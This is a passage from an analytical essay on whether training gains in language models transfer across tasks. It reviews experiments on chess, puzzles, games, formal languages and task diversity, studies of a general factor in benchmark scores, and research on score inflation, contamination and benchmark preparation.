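Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, examined the limits of transfer within chess. They trained a network on over 500 million positions, each paired with the best move according to the chess program Stockfish. They did not train it on ordinary text, and they tested only its chess. On normal positions, its moves were always legal and matched Stockfish's first choice 56% of the time. On starting positions with the back-row pieces shuffled, 96% of its moves were legal but only 23% matched. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% were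 legal and 2% matched.

The network's ability to follow the rules therefore carried over to unfamiliar boards much better than its ability to choose good moves. Part of the drop in matches may come from the measure, since an opening position often has several good moves. This explanation is less likely for the boards full of knights, where Stockfish's ten best moves included the network's choice only 14% of the time.

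### Logic puzzles and simple games

Puzzles have produced larger gains in distant subjects than chess has. Yang and colleagues had already found that practising puzzles about liars and truth-tellers raised a model's mathematics score by 24 points, but even random rewards can produce large gains on that test in some models. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) used a much harder mathematics test and measured Pass@32. The researchers took a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model that had learned to follow instructions but had not yet had any RL, then trained it on four kinds of grid puzzle and no mathematics.

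The model first imitated correct puzzle solutions from DeepSeek Reasoner, a stronger model. Its Pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, rose from 16% to 23%. RL on the puzzles then raised it to 29%. The researchers also trained a classifier to label each part of a solution, for example as calculating, checking, proposing a tentative idea or abandoning an approach. Before the training, the model almost never proposed tentative ideas or abandoned approaches in its mathematics solutions. After imitation, it averaged about two tentative ideas and 0.4 abandoned approaches per solution. RL cut these figures to 0.6 and 0.08, and the model instead calculated and checked in longer runs.

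RL on puzzles changed how the model did mathematics, partly for the worse. When a model usually finds the right approach to its training puzzles, it can earn rewards fastest by no longer considering other approaches. The researchers therefore gave extra reward for correct solutions that the model was unlikely to write before RL. With this bonus, tentative ideas and changes of approach became more common again, and Pass@32 rose to 36%.

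This is good evidence that training on puzzles can help with hard mathematics, but a third of the 20-point gain came from imitating a stronger model. In that stage, the model may have learned a style of reasoning that it could have learned equally well from solutions to any kind of problem. A fairer control would train it on DeepSeek Reasoner's answers to other tasks, such as questions about history. The later gains of six and seven points are only six and seven problems, so chance may explain part of them. Puzzles may also help less outside mathematics. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that RL on puzzles improved mathematics but not programming.

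Simple games have had similar effects. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had language models play three games against themselves: noughts and crosses, a very simple form of poker and a trading negotiation. The program rewarded each player according to the result. Because one side may have a built-in advantage, such as moving first, it compared each result with the average for the same side of the same game:

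advantage = result of the game − average result for that side

Without this adjustment, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps, and their gains on other tests disappeared. Liu, Guan and colleagues saw a similar decline when their agents had to act without reasoning.

The table shows the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The control is the same model trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger Qwen model.

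| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitating expert poker | 37.4% |
| Imitating all three games | 39.7% |
| Self-play at poker | 43.4% |
| Self-play at all three games | 44.5% |

The control shows that exposure to expert play does not explain the whole gain. It does not show how much of the gain depended on rewarding wins, because the imitating models were not trained with RL. A control that rewarded players at random would help to separate the effect of rewarding wins from the effect of RL itself.

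Training only on simple poker raised the model's score on MMLU-Pro, one of the eight tests, from 47.2% to 57.7%. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and poker contains no history or biology, so the model must have become better at using knowledge from pretraining. The untrained model's prompt for this test included solved examples, so unfamiliarity with the answer format is unlikely to explain the difference. The gain may instead come from practice in reasoning before answering. Consistent with this, a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions gained only 2 points on average across the eight tests. However, a DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason at length also improved, so the games may have added something more.

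### Formal languages before ordinary text

The closest counterpart to studying Latin is *pre-pretraining*, which means training a model on an artificial language before it sees any English. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) uses artificial languages made of strings of symbols that follow simple rules. In *k*-Dyck, every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket and pairs must nest, as in "([])". In *k*-Shuffle Dyck, pairs may cross, as in "([)]". In *ww*, each string is a sequence of symbols followed by an exact copy.

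To account for the benefit of extra training, the control models first received additional ordinary text instead of an artificial language. Models that started with either of the two bracket languages went on to predict English better than the control models did. The copying language never helped with prediction. Too much training on the languages that did help made the models worse at English. All four artificial languages improved performance on grammar tests, but the additional ordinary text did not.

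Brackets and English probably both require the model to keep track of distant connections. In the sentence "The keys that the man dropped are here", a reader has to connect "are" with "keys" across the words in between, much as they would match a closing bracket to its opening one. If this explains the transfer, the case supports the theory of identical elements more than the theory of formal discipline, because a language without the right structure did not improve prediction. Transfer from brackets to English is far in content, but both tasks require the model to predict the next symbol in a sequence.

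Later work has made the finding less certain. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) investigated several human languages and concluded that the method does not always help. It also notes that one of the most striking results, a 33% reduction in the text a one-billion-parameter model needed, came from a single training run. Earlier studies also differ on which artificial languages help. One found that nested patterns work better than flat ones, another that crossing patterns work better than nested ones, and a third found no direct transfer to English.

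*Logic Before Language* (2026) trained models to write the next step of a formal logical derivation before training them on 100 billion tokens of web text. It reports that this practice helped the models acquire skills. It compared them with models that had practised bracket languages or simple procedures such as sorting, and with models that had no such practice. Comparing several artificial tasks helps show whether logic itself matters or whether any structured practice would work.

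### The number and variety of tasks

Training on a single task can teach a model habits that work only in that task's setting, so a natural remedy is to train on many tasks. The classic evidence comes from instruction tuning, which trains a model on a large collection of tasks that each begin with a written instruction. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google trained a 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 datasets. They grouped the datasets by task type, such as translation or summarizing, and tested the model on types they had left out of training.

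The model outperformed the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt. Training on more types of task also improved its performance on new types. Models with eight billion parameters or fewer got worse at new types of task, perhaps because learning the training tasks took up all their capacity. A control trained on the same datasets without the instructions did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning to follow instructions, a component that nearly all the tasks shared.

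Raventós and colleagues (2023) looked for the point at which variety makes a model stop memorizing, in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*. They trained small networks on artificial problems that each had a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. The network saw several examples of an input **x** with an output *y*, where *y* was **w** · **x** plus random noise, and had to predict the output for a new input. There are two good ways to do this. A network that has memorized its training tasks can work out which of them best fit the examples:

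estimate of **w** = Σ **w**ᵢ exp(−Eᵢ ÷ 2σ²) ÷ Σ exp(−Eᵢ ÷ 2σ²)

Here **w**ᵢ is the list for training task *i*, Eᵢ is the sum of its squared errors on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This method works very well on training tasks but fails on new ones, because it can only combine lists it already knows. The general method, ridge regression, works out **w** from the examples alone:

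estimate of **w** = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀ**y**

X contains the example inputs, **y** contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. When trained on few distinct tasks, the networks behaved like the memorizing formula. In the main experiment, they switched to behaving like ridge regression somewhere between about 16,000 and 33,000 distinct training tasks, and could then solve tasks they had never seen.

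The experiment shows that a larger variety of tasks can change the kind of solution a network learns. But all its tasks came from one family with one general solution, so even success on new tasks was near transfer. AI developers can buy hundreds of thousands of office tasks, but no single formula solves them all. The variety of methods that tasks require may therefore matter more than the number of tasks.

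The experiments with agents and games suggest that training on a greater variety of tasks does not always add much. In *SPIRAL*, poker alone produced 9.4 of the 10.5 points that all three games produced together. Xi and colleagues trained agents in two environments in succession and found that a poorly chosen second environment could undo the benefit of the first. Training in TextCraft, a game about crafting items, raised the larger model's WebShop score to 38.3%, but further training in BabyAI lowered it to 23.0%. Order also mattered, since an agent that trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 16 points higher in TextCraft than one that trained in the reverse order.

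Broad early training can also protect some skills during later training but make others easier to lose. Before some of their RL runs, Liu and colleagues had the model imitate attempts at WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. RL in Sokoban then lowered its WebShop score from 38.3% to 34.0%, while the score of a model without this preparation fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. But RL in WebShop lowered the prepared model's score on Sokoban, which was not among the tasks it had imitated, from 14.1% to 9.0%, and left the other model's Sokoban score almost unchanged.

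### Training a model to learn across tasks

A different approach is to reward a model for learning from one task to the next. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of ten related games that share a hidden rule. In one game, the model has to find a number between 1 and 1,000, and after each guess it is told whether the target is higher or lower. The hidden rule is that the target always comes from a small set, such as 137 and 793. A player who notices this can try those numbers first instead of starting a new search each time. The model's parameters stay fixed during a sequence, so it has to learn from the record of earlier games in its prompt.

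For each kind of game, the researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on complete sequences of ten games, rewarding its total score. A second copy, the active control, practised games of the same kind one at a time. The table shows both copies' total scores on sequences with the training rules and on sequences with new rules.

| Game | Familiar rules: single games | Familiar rules: sequences | New rules: single games | New rules: sequences |
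|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 3.36 | 5.78 | 4.03 | 6.11 |
| Mastermind | 5.12 | 7.13 | 3.48 | 4.29 |
| Hangman | 5.53 | 6.48 | 5.90 | 6.84 |
| Word ladder | 8.80 | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.35 |
| Secretary (choosing a candidate) | 7.07 | 7.60 | 4.43 | 4.31 |
| Wordle | 3.26 | 6.23 | 3.07 | 5.07 |

Training on sequences gave an average advantage of 39% with familiar rules and 26% with new ones. To find out why, Mittal and colleagues had one model play the early number-guessing games and the other continue from the same record. The model trained on sequences collected slightly more useful information in the early games, but its advantage came mainly from making better use of whatever information it had. Variety also helped, as a model trained on sequences from four different games scored 19% higher on average than models each trained on one.

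The evidence is weaker for games the model wasn't trained on. When the researchers trained a model on three of the four games and tested it on the fourth, its total score was on average 14% higher than the untrained model's, but they did not compare it with a model trained on single games. In number guessing, the trained model still did 9% worse in the last game of a sequence than in the first. In hangman, it improved less over the sequence than the untrained model, partly because it started from a higher score. Some of the benefit therefore seems to be ordinary transfer, where training on some games makes a model better at others from the start.

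The distinction matters for Patel's biologist, whose slides look different from those of any other laboratory. A model trained on many kinds of slide might start with better guesses, but the biologist also needs it to improve as it sees more of that laboratory's slides. The results with new rules show that RL can teach a model to improve this way within a familiar game. To show the same for an unfamiliar game, an experiment would have to compare training on many games with training on one, and find that the model trained on many clearly improves as the sequence goes on.

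## What a common factor in benchmark scores shows

Controlled experiments on transfer are expensive, and most of them use small models. Published benchmark scores cover hundreds of models, including the strongest. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, so a single statistical dimension, called the general factor, accounts for much of the variation in scores. Transfer between tasks is one of several possible causes of this factor.

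### How to extract a general factor

The table gives invented scores for four models on three tests, in per cent. The last column is the result of the calculation.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Law | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 20 | −1.8 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 | −1.3 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 80 | +1.3 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 | +1.8 |

The calculation starts by putting the tests on a common scale. Each score becomes its distance from the test's average, divided by the test's standard deviation. The next step is to see how closely the tests agree. Here mathematics has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other two tests, and programming and law have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that separates the models most:

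component = *w*₁ × mathematics + *w*₂ × programming + *w*₃ × law

The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger variance. The best weights are 0.61, 0.56 and 0.56, which give the first component a variance of 2.47. Each of the three rescaled tests has a variance of 1, so the first component accounts for 82% of the total variance of 3. The second component, which must be uncorrelated with the first, contrasts programming with law and accounts for another 13%.

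These percentages depend partly on the number of tests. If *K* tests all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, then

share of the first component = (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *K*

A single component holds 33% of the variance of three unrelated tests (*r* = 0), but less than 3% of the variance of 39. A component that holds half the variance is therefore much stronger evidence of a common pattern with 39 tests than with three.

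### One large component and a small one

The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark scores into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To do this, Epoch AI assumes that each model has one level of capability, much like a chess player's rating. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which measures how quickly scores rise with capability. In its simplest form, the model is

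expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The formula assumes that one number is enough to describe each model, so the index alone can't be evidence for that assumption. The evidence is how well the formula predicts the scores.

Greg Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI used a version of the index built from 39 benchmarks, and the index's predictions were close to the actual scores. He also ran a principal component analysis, which does not assume a single dimension. The first component explained about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it, including 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond, 0.28 for a set of mock AIME problems and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. Many models lacked scores on many of the tests, so Burnham estimated each missing score from the five most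 similar models. This may have made the scores look more consistent than they are.

The second component was only slightly larger than one would expect in random data. It had positive weights on agent tasks, such as office work in a simulated company (0.42) and operating a desktop computer (0.37 and 0.35 on two tests). It had negative weights on questions about videos (−0.35), a visual reasoning test (−0.28) and the hardest problems in FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. This suggests a limit to transfer, though the component is too weak to be strong evidence.

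Other analyses also find one dominant dimension. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. If the correlations arose mainly because benchmarks covered the same subject, this gap should be much larger.

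### Newer and larger models

Part of the agreement between benchmarks reflects progress over time. Epoch AI points out that its data for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and that models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) estimated how much release dates contribute to the common factor. Across 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the analysis on the models' distances above or below the line. The first component still explained 77% of the variance in those distances. Release date therefore explains part of the factor, but subtracting a linear trend can't remove the effect of model size, which varies widely among models released in the same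 month.

Krakauer also looked for specialization by removing the first component and correlating the remaining scores. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with all ten averaging −0.24. Most of this pattern follows from the arithmetic, though Krakauer took it as a sign of separate abilities beneath the general one. When five tests have nearly equal weights, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so a model above expectation on one test has to be below it on others. Pure noise would give an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53).

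The common factor may reflect a model's size more than its release date. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor seemed to be largely a proxy for the number of parameters. Psychologists don't have an equivalent problem with people, because no single known quantity predicts a person's test scores nearly as well. Models built on the same base model also share many of its strengths. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* treats the base model as a common cause that researchers have to control for before they interpret the correlations.

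Unequal preparation is another possible cause. If some developers prepare their models for every test and others for none, the scores will correlate even without any general ability. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, removed this difference by giving 61 models the same preparation. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each of 24 benchmarks, then tested the copy on that benchmark.

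Equal preparation strengthened the common factor. The first component's share rose from 70% to 86%, and among Qwen models from 74% to 93%. Two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time, up from about 76%. If unequal preparation had produced the common factor, equal preparation should have weakened it. The increase shows that unequal preparation had obscured some of the common factor.

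The first component also rose with the computing power used in pretraining. Models with more pretraining learned nearly every test better, like Sutskever's second student, who did well after only 100 hours of practice. But this is evidence about aptitude, not transfer, because no copy was trained on one test and then evaluated on another. The models were also fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests were multiple-choice.

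### Differences between developers

If one ability lay behind every score, developers should all improve along roughly the same line. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, checked this for two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software) and GPQA Diamond (science), using 34 models from 10 developers. The correlation was 0.72, and the best-fitting line was

science score = 0.513 × software score + 46.4

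Individual developers' models departed from this line. Across Google's models, each extra point in software was associated with 1.15 more points in science, compared with only 0.23 across DeepSeek's. Amin interprets this fivefold difference as a measure of how well each developer's training methods work.

There is little evidence for that. Google's slope comes from five models and DeepSeek's from four. Google's depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small, fast model with a low science score. Without it, the slope falls to about 0.57, close to the overall figure. DeepSeek's earliest model also scored 16.8% in software, while Google's scored 60.4%, so the two slopes describe different stages of progress.

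Test settings also affect where a model falls relative to the line. Giving GPT-5.4 more computing power for each answer moved it by 7.8 points, with no change in its training. That is almost as much as the typical model's distance from the line, which is 8.2 points. Some of what looks like a developer's priorities may therefore come from how much computing power a model could use during the test.

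How well a single dimension works also depends on who takes the tests. Most people do almost perfectly on the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI but hardly better than guessing on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore includes people alongside models and rates each on four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. Using four abilities predicted scores left out of the analysis much better than using a single dimension. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the calculation gave different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new release in a family of models usually improves on the last. The better predictions are therefore good evidence for more than one dimension, but weaker evidence for these particular four.

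### The same scores from different causes

Burnham's deep and contingent worlds can produce exactly the same scores. Suppose models A, B, C and D in the first table have general abilities of 20, 40, 60 and 80. Each score equals the model's ability, with four exceptions. In programming, A scores 20 points higher than its ability and B 20 points lower. In law, C scores 20 points higher and D 20 points lower.

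Suppose no general ability exists. The four developers spend $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $4 million on training for *each* test, and every million adds 20 points on that test and nothing on the others. If we make the same four exceptions as before, every score in the table is unchanged. The correlations are therefore unchanged too, and the first component still accounts for 82% of the variance. Because both cases produce the same table, no analysis of it could distinguish them.

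The difference appears when B's developer spends another $1 million on mathematics and nothing else changes:

| Model B | Mathematics | Programming | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| After, if training raises one general ability | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| After, if training raises separate skills | 60 | 20 | 40 |

A third possibility is that a general ability exists but depends on a model's size and pretraining, while training for a particular test raises only the score on that test. B would again score 60, 20 and 40. So even proof that one ability underlies all benchmark scores would not show that benchmark training improves it. This possibility fits the link that Kearns and Zhang and colleagues found between the common factor and scale, and the narrow gains in many of the controlled experiments.

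In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation for why human test scores correlate, which Krakauer also considers for language models. Each test may use many small, independent components, and tests correlate because they share some of them. If each test used 73 out of 100 components, chosen at random, two tests would share about 53 on average. When every component matters equally, the correlation is the number of shared components divided by the number each test uses, so here it would be 53 ÷ 73, or about 0.73. This is also the median correlation Epoch AI found across all its pairs of benchmarks.

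Thomson's theory extends Thorndike and Woodworth's idea of identical elements to a whole set of tests. It involves no general ability, yet training that improved one component would help a little on every test that used it. The spread of the benefit would depend on which components the training improved, and the correlations don't show which ones those are.

### Practice and general intelligence in people

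Human intelligence tests show a similar pattern. People who do well on one usually do well on others, and according to Krakauer the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. Psychologists call this general factor *g*. They agree that the correlations exist but disagree about whether *g* is a real ability that causes them or only a summary of them.

If practice on intelligence tests improved *g*, people should gain most on the tests that measure it best. *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (te Nijenhuis et al., 2007) combined 64 studies in which people took the same set of tests twice. It compared each test's *g* loading, which measures how closely its scores follow the general factor, with the average gain on the second attempt. After several statistical corrections, the correlation was perfectly negative, with the smallest gains on the tests most closely related to *g*.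 The researchers concluded that practice had not raised *g*.

That conclusion goes further than the method allows. The gain on any test can have two sources:

gain on a test = *g* loading × rise in *g* + gain specific to that test

Suppose practice raises *g* by 0.25 standard deviations and also teaches tricks that work best on the tests with low *g* loadings. The gains below are in standard deviations.

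| Test | *g* loading | Gain from *g* | Specific gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Copying symbols | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The correlation between loadings and total gains is exactly −1, although *g* has risen. The method also ignores how much the gains differ between tests. Total gains of 0.25, 0.26 and 0.27 would give the same correlation, even though practice would have helped almost equally on all three tests.

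Another weakness is that the corrections strengthen the observed correlation to allow for measurement error and similar problems, so a perfect result depends on every correction being right. Most of the data came from people who retook the tests without any training. Only a separate set of South African data, which te Nijenhuis and colleagues analysed alongside the 64 studies, involved training. A better method would fit a statistical model to each person's scores before and after practice, to estimate the change in *g* separately from the specific gains.

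The randomized trials of memory training are stronger evidence for the same conclusion. People improved at the task they practised but not on tests of fluid intelligence. Practice gains can therefore be narrow in people even though their test scores share a strong general factor.

### A targeted intervention or an unusual test

For language models, the most direct evidence would come from adding training for one benchmark, changing nothing else and retesting the model on all the others, as B's developer did in the example. If the training raised the common factor, the other scores should rise in proportion to their weights. In Burnham's analysis, the weight was 0.28 for the mock AIME problems and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, so the software score should rise about 0.8 times as much as the mathematics score, on the scale of that analysis.

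In the experiments with RL on mathematics, models improved less in programming than in mathematics, and little or not at all in law and medicine. This counts against the idea that mathematics training raises a single ability behind all the scores, at least in small models trained on one subject. A developer could run a more informative experiment by removing one type of training task from a large mixture and measuring which scores fall.

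Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they can look for the kind of unusual test Burnham proposed. Several of Epoch AI's newer benchmarks come close. *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses computer-generated positions that appear in no other source. *Mystery Game Puzzles* goes further by keeping the game secret, so developers can't prepare for it. A third benchmark uses an obscure board game, Earthborne Rangers, and plots each model's score beside the score predicted by Epoch AI's capability index.

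Each design has limits. New chess positions prevent memorization, but a developer can still train a model to play chess. An unusual test can also have unnoticed flaws. Epoch AI banned one card from the board game after GPT-6 Astra used it to reach a perfect score in more than half of its attempts. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists all three tests among the 59 benchmarks in the index, so a fair comparison would have to leave each test out of the index when predicting scores on it.

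Larger models might do better even on a test that nobody had prepared for, because they are larger. To isolate the effect of benchmark training, researchers would need to compare two copies of the same base model, one trained for many benchmarks and the other given the same amount of training on ordinary text. If the first did clearly better on the unfamiliar test, benchmark training would have improved something beyond the benchmarks. If the two did equally well, the published scores would still contain a general factor, but benchmark training would not be raising it.

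## Whether gains hold on fresh tests and in real work

An unfamiliar test can also show whether gains on a familiar one are real. American schools needed such a check in the 1980s, when many states and districts began to judge teachers and schools by their pupils' test scores. Scores usually rose in the first few years, but critics suspected score inflation, meaning that scores had risen more than the knowledge they were supposed to measure.

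### One school district and two tests

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district, which they left unnamed. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test (Test C). It then switched to a similar one (Test B) and published each school's results. In 1990, after teachers had worked with Test B for four years, the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

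The table gives the median school's score in "grade equivalents". A 3.7 is the score of an average pupil seven months into third grade, when the district held its tests.

| Subject | Test C in 1986 (in use) | Test B in 1987 (first year) | Test B in 1990 (in use) | Test C in 1990 (no longer in use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
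| Vocabulary | 3.8 | – | 3.6 | 3.4 |

Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the new test was introduced, then recovered. On the old test, the median school was four months behind its 1986 level, although parents who saw only the published results would have thought that pupils were learning more each year. Test C scores were also relative to an older national sample. After adjusting for this, Koretz and colleagues found that the mathematics score on Test C was six months below the Test B score. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C.

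The fall from 4.25 to 3.83 suggests that part of a school's score depended on familiarity with one particular test. It doesn't prove that pupils knew less mathematics than in 1986, because pupils in 1986 had the advantage of a test their teachers knew well. The evidence from reading is weaker. Reading scores on Test C had fallen too, but scores on Test B had hardly risen since its first year, and in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both.

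To check whether pupils had tried less hard on a test that didn't count, the researchers gave some of them a parallel form of Test B, with new questions written to the same plan, a few weeks after the official test. This form didn't count either, yet scores were within one month of the official ones in every subject. The researchers also wrote their own test, which covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions. They compared the two tests in two other districts to measure how much harder theirs was. Even after they allowed for the extra difficulty, pupils in the original district scored seven months lower on the new test than on Test B in mathematics, and three months lower in reading.

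The study covers only one district, and *Source of Lake Wobegon*, which criticizes the claim that high stakes inflate scores, objects that the study identifies neither the district nor the tests. The study also can't show how much of the gap came from high stakes and how much from teachers' ordinary habit of teaching what a test covers.

Scores held up on the parallel form, which had new questions of the same design, but fell on a different test of the same subject. This is the study's most useful result for anyone interested in language models, because it shows that a new version of a test can miss inflation that a different test would reveal.

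### Fresh copies of old benchmarks

GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems, was one of the most widely used benchmarks for early language models. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data, wrote more than a thousand new problems to match it in style and difficulty, and called the new set GSM1k. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that some models scored up to about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Scores tended to drop more for models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text, which suggests that those models had memorized some of it. The best models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

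Developers can also look for copied questions before training. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find identical passages, near-duplicates and paraphrased tasks. The comparison includes the full text of each task but not the reference answers.

Both methods control for contamination but not for preparation for a type of question. GSM1k resembles the parallel form of Test B. A model that does as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K has learned to solve short word problems with one numerical answer, but may or may not be better at planning a household budget.

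Developers can also make a model look better by choosing which scores to publish, even without any special training. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 63% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 39% in only one announcement. They think the developers probably ran other tests too. If a developer runs 50 tests and publishes only the ten largest gains, the average published gain will be larger than the average across all 50.

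### Giving every model the same preparation

Developers can legitimately prepare a model for a kind of test without using any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". For example, some add questions with answers to the pretraining text. Others try several mixtures of pretraining text and keep the one that leads to the best benchmark scores.

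To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects. They then compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. Newer models often had more computing power for pretraining, so the researchers separated its effect from that of age:

accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θ* × *N*

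Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, and *c* is the level below which models score no better than guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is how much higher a newer model scores than an older one pretrained with the same computing power.

Next, the researchers gave every model the same fine-tuning. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. In a further experiment, they fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with copies that had not been fine-tuned. The table shows the advantages in percentage points.

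| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned older models over untouched copies | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further fine-tuning of both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models lost their advantage once all the models had the same preparation, and a little fine-tuning gave older models a similar advantage. Part of the apparent progress in knowledge and mathematics therefore came from preparation.

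Memorized questions are unlikely to explain the MMLU result. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also used ARC, a school science test, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The usual scoring program for these tests checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options in the prompt. Scored this way, newer models had no significant advantage over older ones. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models did much better. The questions were the same, so the newer models must have been better at handling lists of options.

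Training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems can teach a model some mathematics. Equal GSM8K scores after fine-tuning therefore show that the older models could acquire the same skill, not that the newer models' original advantage was fake. In 2024, anyone who needed a word problem solved and had no time to fine-tune a model was still better off with a newer one. But that skill came from practice on similar problems, so it is near transfer.

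All these models date from before developers made heavy use of RL on reasoning tasks. But Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt later used the same research method in their study of benchmark rankings.

### Training on the test itself

If a fresh copy of a test reveals little, how much does a model gain from seeing the test itself? Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a model by RL on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then gave both the test. They call the difference the Oracle Performance Gap:

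gap = (score after training on test questions − score after training on training questions) ÷ score after training on test questions

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Before RL | RL on training questions | RL on test questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.16 |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.66 |
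| HeadQA (medicine) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.53 |

Seeing the test questions in advance barely raised scores. Chen and colleagues found similarly small differences with a Llama model, with another RL method, and on tests of medicine and logic. They conclude that performance on unseen questions is no longer a good measure of how well an RL-trained model generalizes.

Another reading is that RL on this scale teaches a model very little about any particular question. A model that had memorized the answers would score nearly 100% on MATH, but the one trained on the test questions scored 74%. On three of the four benchmarks, training on a tenth of the questions produced at least 90% of the gain. A few hundred or thousand exam questions can't have taught the model much medicine, yet its HeadQA score rose by 23 points. Before training, it had scored lower on that test than a model less than half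 its size, so it was probably losing marks for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. This fits the evidence that RL often brings out abilities a model already has.

The gaps were much larger with SFT, up to 36%. But SFT seems to have damaged these models. Even the copy fine-tuned on the MATH test questions scored only 64%, down from 69% before fine-tuning, so the gaps are better evidence of poor fine-tuning than of memorization.

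Three further experiments changed the conditions. In the first, the researchers trained models on 2,000 similar problems and tested them on five sets that were increasingly different from those problems. They measured similarity with a program that compares the meaning of two texts. The table shows the change in score from RL, in percentage points.

| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
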